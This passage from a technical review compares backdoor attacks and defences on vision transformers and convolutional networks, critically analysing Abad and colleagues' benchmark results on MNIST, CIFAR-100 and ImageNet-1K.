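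Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, are more pessimistic. They argue that transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to triggers that fill one of the squares, because attention lets a single square influence all the others. Their attack, BadViT, optimises a trigger to draw the network's attention away from the object, and a variant makes the trigger less visible. BadViT resisted the defence that drops squares. Neural Cleanse still flagged the backdoored transformers, but it gave them a lower anomaly index than convolutional networks and identified the wrong target class.

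The trigger's shape may explain part of this disagreement over dropping squares. If a defence drops 10% of the squares at random, a trigger confined to one square survives intact 90% of the time, while one spread over four squares does so only 66% of the time. An attacker who knows how the transformer divides the image can therefore choose a trigger that is harder to disrupt.

The three groups agree that vision transformers can be backdoored, but disagree mainly about how they compare with convolutional networks. BackdoorBench's undefended CIFAR-10 models show hardly any difference at a poisoning rate of 10%. ASR for BadNets was 94.1% on ViT-B/16 and 95.0% on PreAct-ResNet18, and for Blend it was 99.7% and 99.9%. But almost any network learns the backdoor at that rate, and only the transformer was pretrained. In *IU*, which used much lower poisoning rates on ImageNet-1K, the transformer was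 harder to backdoor than ResNet-18, though the attacker had designed the triggers using a ResNet-18. Yuan and colleagues designed theirs for transformers, so each architecture's apparent weakness may partly reflect which one the triggers were designed for.

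## One set of defences tested on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K

BackdoorBench includes attacks on ImageNet-1K but no defences there. Abad and colleagues partly filled this gap in a study published in November 2025, which tested 13 repairs and filters on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on each dataset. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift removed the backdoors and kept the networks accurate, and its success may depend on how the researchers trained the networks.

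### What 183 papers on defences report

The study surveys defence papers from nine security and machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2025. Most of the papers tested their defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the study's conclusion states that 73% used *only* those two. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that most of the papers use three datasets.

About 65% of the papers from machine-learning conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a defence repaired the network or ruined it. Few papers discuss how their defence affects a network that never had a backdoor, and only about 5% report running time, which can make a defence impractical on a dataset of over a million photographs.

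The papers also tend to test the same things. ResNet is the most common family of networks, BadNets and Blend are the most common attacks, and the newest defence commonly used for comparison is ABL, from 2021. Only about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it.

### Attack success without a defence

Abad and colleagues trained networks with 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images poisoned, and others with none poisoned. They used BadNets, Blend, WaNet's warp, AdvDoor's optimised pattern and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The table gives each attack's average ASR without a defence, and its third column gives the clean accuracy of the unpoisoned network.

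| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | AdvDoor | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.4% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 54.4% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.9% | 97.4% | 51.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% | 84.0% |
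| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 72.4% | 98.0% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 99.7% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 79.1% | 99.3% | 49.6% | 45.3% | 100% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 91.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 45.5% | 95.8% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 79.7% | 84.7% | 49.0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | VGG-19 | 67.7% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 49.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | DenseNet-121 | 69.6% | 79.8% | 89.8% | 68.1% | 0% | 1.0% |
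| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 82.4% | 79.9% | 90.8% | 47.9% | 0% | 0.2% |

For BadNets, the dataset mattered much more than the network. ASR was nearly 100% on MNIST, 97% to 99% on CIFAR-100 and 80% to 83% on ImageNet-1K, and the four networks were within four points of each other on each dataset. The vision transformer learned the patch about as well as the convolutional networks.

The drop on ImageNet-1K may not be real, however. BadNets had almost the same average ASR on three quite different networks, between 79.7% and 79.9%. Four successful runs and one failed run would produce this average, and one of the study's five poisoning rates is zero. The results for the SCALE-UP filter also suggest that BadNets worked better than this, since the average ASR with that filter was 99.7% at a poisoning rate of 20%. But BadNets' average on VGG-19 and all four of Blend's averages on ImageNet-1K are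 above 80%, which is the maximum if one run in five fails. The paper doesn't give the undefended ASR at each rate, which would settle the question.

Blend had a lower ASR on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-1K for all three convolutional networks, so attacks don't always get weaker as datasets get larger. The number of poisoned images may explain part of this, since a rate of 0.5% is 250 images on CIFAR-100 and about 6,400 on ImageNet-1K. The transformer learned Blend almost perfectly on CIFAR-100. WaNet's success varied most between networks on MNIST, where it nearly always worked on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 but only about half the time on the other two.

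Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, the attacker has too few images to poison, because an entire class is only about 0.1% of the data. Class size can't explain the failure on MNIST, where each class is about 10% of the data. The digits may be so easy to recognise that the network learns little about the trigger from correctly labelled images.

AdvDoor's failures are harder to explain. It relabels the images it poisons, so class size doesn't limit it, and at a 20% poisoning rate its pattern would appear on about 256,000 ImageNet photographs. A network would normally learn a fixed pattern that appears so often with the same label. Abad and colleagues write that they left out some results because of "incompatibility" or because the attack was ineffective. The near-zero ASRs could therefore come from a problem with the implementation rather than from resistance in the datasets.

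### Planting a second backdoor as a defence

On MNIST, the best results came from Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), a defence that Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, designed for defenders who control the training process. The defender plants a second backdoor that is strong enough to override the attacker's. Its trigger, $d$, changes every label according to a rule $h$ that the defender can reverse. When the network is in use, the defender adds $d$ to every image and converts the prediction back:

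$$\hat{y} = h^{-1}\big(F(x \oplus d)\big),$$

where $F$ is the network and $x \oplus d$ is the image with the defensive trigger.

Suppose $h$ adds one to every class number, and frogs are class 6. The network learns to classify a frog with the defensive trigger as class 7, and the defender subtracts one to get 6. If the image also contains the attacker's trigger, the network should still output 7, because it has learned to follow the defensive trigger.

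With a rule like this one, PDB is much like the all-to-all attack in BadNets, but used as a defence. The rule may be harder to learn with more classes.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100

On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and usually lowered ASR to below 10%. NAD came second. Many defences preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy but harmed the transformer's.

The CIFAR-100 table below gives averages over attacks and networks, and includes several defences that are new here. Trap and Replace is designed to confine the backdoor to one part of the network, which the defender then replaces. CBD changes training so that the network doesn't rely on the trigger. AIBD repairs the network using adversarial attacks, compatibility clustering filters the data before training, and BadExpert checks images sent to a trained network. Without poison, the undefended networks averaged 79.9%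 clean accuracy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 59.9% | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
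| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Compatibility clustering | 69.2% | 68.5% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |

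NAD and PDB offered the best balance of clean accuracy and ASR, but their average ASRs of 20% to 37% combine very low values for some attacks with very high values for others. They cut ASR to 1% or less against triggers such as the BadNets patch but failed to stop Narcissus. The average of about 20% that remained at the higher poisoning rates would fit a failure against just one of the other four attacks, most likely AdvDoor.

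The averages also probably exaggerate how much easier backdoors are to repair at higher poisoning rates. Narcissus, the hardest attack, can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% presumably leave it out. PDB's average ASR fell from 36.7% to 22.0% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%, and NAD's fell similarly. If Narcissus still had its undefended ASR of about 69% after these defences, leaving it out would account for more than half of both drops. These results therefore only weakly support the pattern in BackdoorBench, where some backdoors became easier to repair at high poisoning rates.

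The performance of Trap and Replace depended most clearly on the network. It cut average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with a clean accuracy of about 63%, but left an ASR of about 51% on the transformer. It was also one of the few defences that gave a usable result against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

The table also allows a rough test of the prediction that spectral signatures should fail once poison makes up half of the target class. For dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-100, the poison's share of that class is 33%, 50%, 83% and 95% at the four poisoning rates. Compatibility clustering can serve as the undefended baseline, because its average ASR of 74% equals the undefended average. Spectral signatures did 15 points better than this baseline at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, two points better at 1%, and no better at 5% or 20%. This fits the prediction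 well, though averages over different attacks and networks can't confirm it.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

Ten of the 13 defences produced results on ImageNet-1K. Compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues allowed some runs 24 hours, and other runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. PDB, the best defence on MNIST, is therefore missing from the ImageNet-1K table.

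| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | ASR, no poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| BadExpert | 78.7% | 76.8% | 0.1% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| CBD | 31.2% | 32.7% | 0.1% | 20.2% | 27.8% | 58.9% | 1.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 20.2% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 78.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
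| Trap and Replace | 14.7% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 97.7% | missing |
| I-BAU | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reback (changes training) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

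Meta-Sift kept average clean accuracy at about 71% and ASR near zero on all four networks and against BadNets, Blend and WaNet. BadExpert preserved accuracy but missed most triggered images. CBD, SCALE-UP, spectral signatures and Trap and Replace all cut the networks' accuracy by more than half, and only Trap and Replace kept ASR low at every poisoning rate. I-BAU, ABL, NAD and Reback made the networks unusable, although ABL did so only when the training data was poisoned.

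### What a collapsed model does to ASR

NAD's odd ASRs on ImageNet-1K come from collapsed models, which assign every image to one class. Such a model has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so the average over several runs is a simple fraction. NAD's ASR is exactly 1/2 at four of the five rates and 3/7 at the other. Reback's ASRs are 1/2, 4/7 and 5/8.

The results from the unpoisoned networks leave little doubt about this. These networks had no backdoor, yet their ASR was 50% after NAD and 62.5% after Reback. A working network without a backdoor would have an ASR close to zero.

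If each collapsed network always predicted one random class, only about one in a thousand would predict the target. A numerical failure could explain why so many did. When training diverges, a network's outputs can become undefined, and common software then returns the first class. Many backdoor experiments use that class as the target, though the paper doesn't state its target class.

A defence that collapses clean accuracy can also look successful if judged only by attack success rate (ASR). On ImageNet-1K at a 1% poisoning rate, I-BAU and Meta-Sift leave similar ASRs of 0.9% and 0.2%. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate also subtracts lost clean accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Using the undefended averages as a baseline, I-BAU scores roughly 0.52 on this measure and Meta-Sift scores 0.87.

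### A consistency score that ignores clean accuracy

Abad and colleagues introduced a score for how consistently a defence works across datasets. For each experiment, they take the ASR on every dataset $D_i$ and measure its average distance from the mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}^{D_i} - \mu\big|.$$

They then average this over all experiments. A score of 0 means that the ASR is the same on every dataset.

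If a defence leaves an ASR of 1% on MNIST, 31% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on ImageNet-1K, the mean is 11%, the distances from the mean are 10, 20 and 10 points, and the score is their average, 13.3. A useless defence that leaves an ASR of 100% on all three datasets gets a perfect score of 0, as does one that makes every network predict the same wrong class.

Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the best scores. On ImageNet-1K, however, clean accuracy was only about 2% after I-BAU and about 14% after Trap and Replace. PDB didn't finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score can be based only on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues point out these failures. The score would be more useful if it covered only runs in which the network stayed accurate.

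### Why Meta-Sift might work only on ImageNet-1K

Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet-1K is surprising because it did so badly on CIFAR-100, where the networks had a clean accuracy of only about 12% even without poison, and ASR reached 68% at the highest poisoning rate. Something other than the dataset probably helped it work almost perfectly with 1,000 classes when it had failed with 100.

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to select clean images for other defences to use, not to repair a network. To report clean accuracy and ASR, Abad and colleagues must have trained a network on the selected images or used the one that Meta-Sift trains during its search. Either way, the network probably had little training. Meta-Sift trains its network for only about two passes through the data, and Zeng and colleagues used selections as small as 1,000 images. A selection of that size would contain ten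 images per class on CIFAR-100, and a clean accuracy of 12% is plausible for a network trained from scratch on so few.

On ImageNet-1K, 1,000 images would be one per class, and even Meta-Sift's usual limit of about 5% of the data is only about 64 per class. Yet Meta-Sift's average clean accuracy was about 71%, almost exactly that of the undefended networks. A network could hardly reach this from scratch with so little training, but one that started from weights already trained on ImageNet could keep the accuracy it had.

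Abad and colleagues don't mention pretrained weights in describing their set-up, but other results suggest that they used them. ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-100, higher than the 85% in BackdoorBench. Transformers of this size do much worse when trained only on CIFAR-100. The 2,798 successful experiments took just over 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each, while training a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K from scratch normally takes days.

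If the ImageNet-1K networks started from clean pretrained weights, Meta-Sift's task was much easier. A network already trained on the thousand classes makes large errors on mislabelled images, and Meta-Sift uses those errors as its signal. This could explain how it found clean images at a poisoning rate of 20%, when about 99.5% of the target class would be poisoned. A defender with a trustworthy pretrained network for the same thousand classes could also use that network as it is and ignore the poisoned data.

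On CIFAR-100, the convolutional networks had no such head start if they were trained from scratch. Meta-Sift selects the same number of images from every class and assumes that most are clean. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 83% of the images in the target class are poisoned, so a random choice of ten would include about eight poisoned ones. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, eight poisoned images among 1,000 supposedly clean ones raised the ASR after I-BAU from 12.6% to 81.8%.

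The transformer fits this explanation less well. The transformer used for CIFAR-100 was almost certainly pretrained too, but its clean accuracy after Meta-Sift can't have been much above 50%, because the average over four networks was 12%. However, its final layer would have been new and may have needed more training than it got. Repeating the ImageNet-1K experiment with randomly initialised networks would test the explanation directly.

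### Default settings and missing runs

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings for every dataset and network. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they could be. I-BAU is probably one of them, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 40% even when there was no backdoor to remove. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR on CIFAR-10, from *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025).

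| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3%, 88.9% | 92.6%, 4.9% | 89.6%, 1.8% |
| Blend | 93.1%, 92.9% | 80.8%, 3.8% | 81.5%, 2.3% |
| WaNet | 90.0%, 97.6% | 93.3%, 10.9% | 90.9%, 1.3% |
| SIG stripes | 92.9%, 89.0% | 81.8%, 6.8% | 89.2%, 18.0% |
| Trojan Attack | 93.0%, 100% | 93.1%, 99.8% | 63.9%, 10.4% |

I-BAU usually lowered clean accuracy by between zero and 12 points here, not by half. The number of classes may explain the difference, or the default settings may suit CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers develop most defences. Because Abad and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 but not CIFAR-10, we can't tell from their results which explanation is right, and it is hard to compare those results with the many papers that use only CIFAR-10.

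Schneider and colleagues used NAD on ImageNet-1K networks without destroying them, because they limited the loss of clean accuracy, but most of the backdoor remained. A gentler version of NAD might therefore have left the backdoor in place in Abad and colleagues' tests instead of making the networks collapse, although a backdoor with one target could be easier to remove.

Missing runs make some averages misleading. Networks protected by BadExpert averaged 78.7% clean accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K, compared with 69.4% for the undefended networks. BadExpert only checks incoming images, so it is unlikely to have raised accuracy by nine points. The transformer was the only undefended network above 71%, so BadExpert probably failed to run on some of the less accurate convolutional networks. If so, its average covers a more accurate set of networks than Meta-Sift's does.

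Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. They don't report repeated runs on ImageNet-1K. The unpoisoned ResNet-18 there was at least six points less accurate than any of the poisoned ones, apparently because its training run went badly. Small differences between networks on ImageNet-1K are therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

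### Newer tests

Defences may be able to do better on CIFAR-100 than Abad and colleagues found. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that gives the network an extra branch during training to absorb the backdoor. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it reduced the ASR of every attack tested to 0%, with the best or second-best clean accuracy among the defences compared. The branch absorbed the backdoor faster than on CIFAR-10, so having more classes may help this approach. But these are the inventors' own tests on one architecture, and independent tests of NAD and PDB with default settings found weaker results than the original papers reported.

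*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) tested defences on ImageNet-10, a subset of ImageNet. The defences process each incoming image and don't change the network, so the backdoor remains. Without a defence, BadNets had an ASR of 96.0% and Blend 99.97%. The paper's method, TRIM, looks for the trigger region and neutralises it. It reduced average ASR to 5.8% for attacks with one target and 6.9% for all-to-all attacks. Clean accuracy was 78.1% and 72.3% respectively, close to that of the undefended networks.

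The paper describes these attacks as "ImageNet-scale", but its test uses photographs like those in ImageNet without the thousand classes or million training images that caused several defences in Abad and colleagues' study to run out of time or memory. A search found no 2026 study that repeats their ImageNet-1K comparison with tuned settings or networks trained from scratch.

Small datasets remain common in new work. *Lite-BD* (2026) tests its defence against ten attacks, but only on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It also changes the network along with the dataset, using VGG-11 for the traffic signs and ResNet-18 for the other two.
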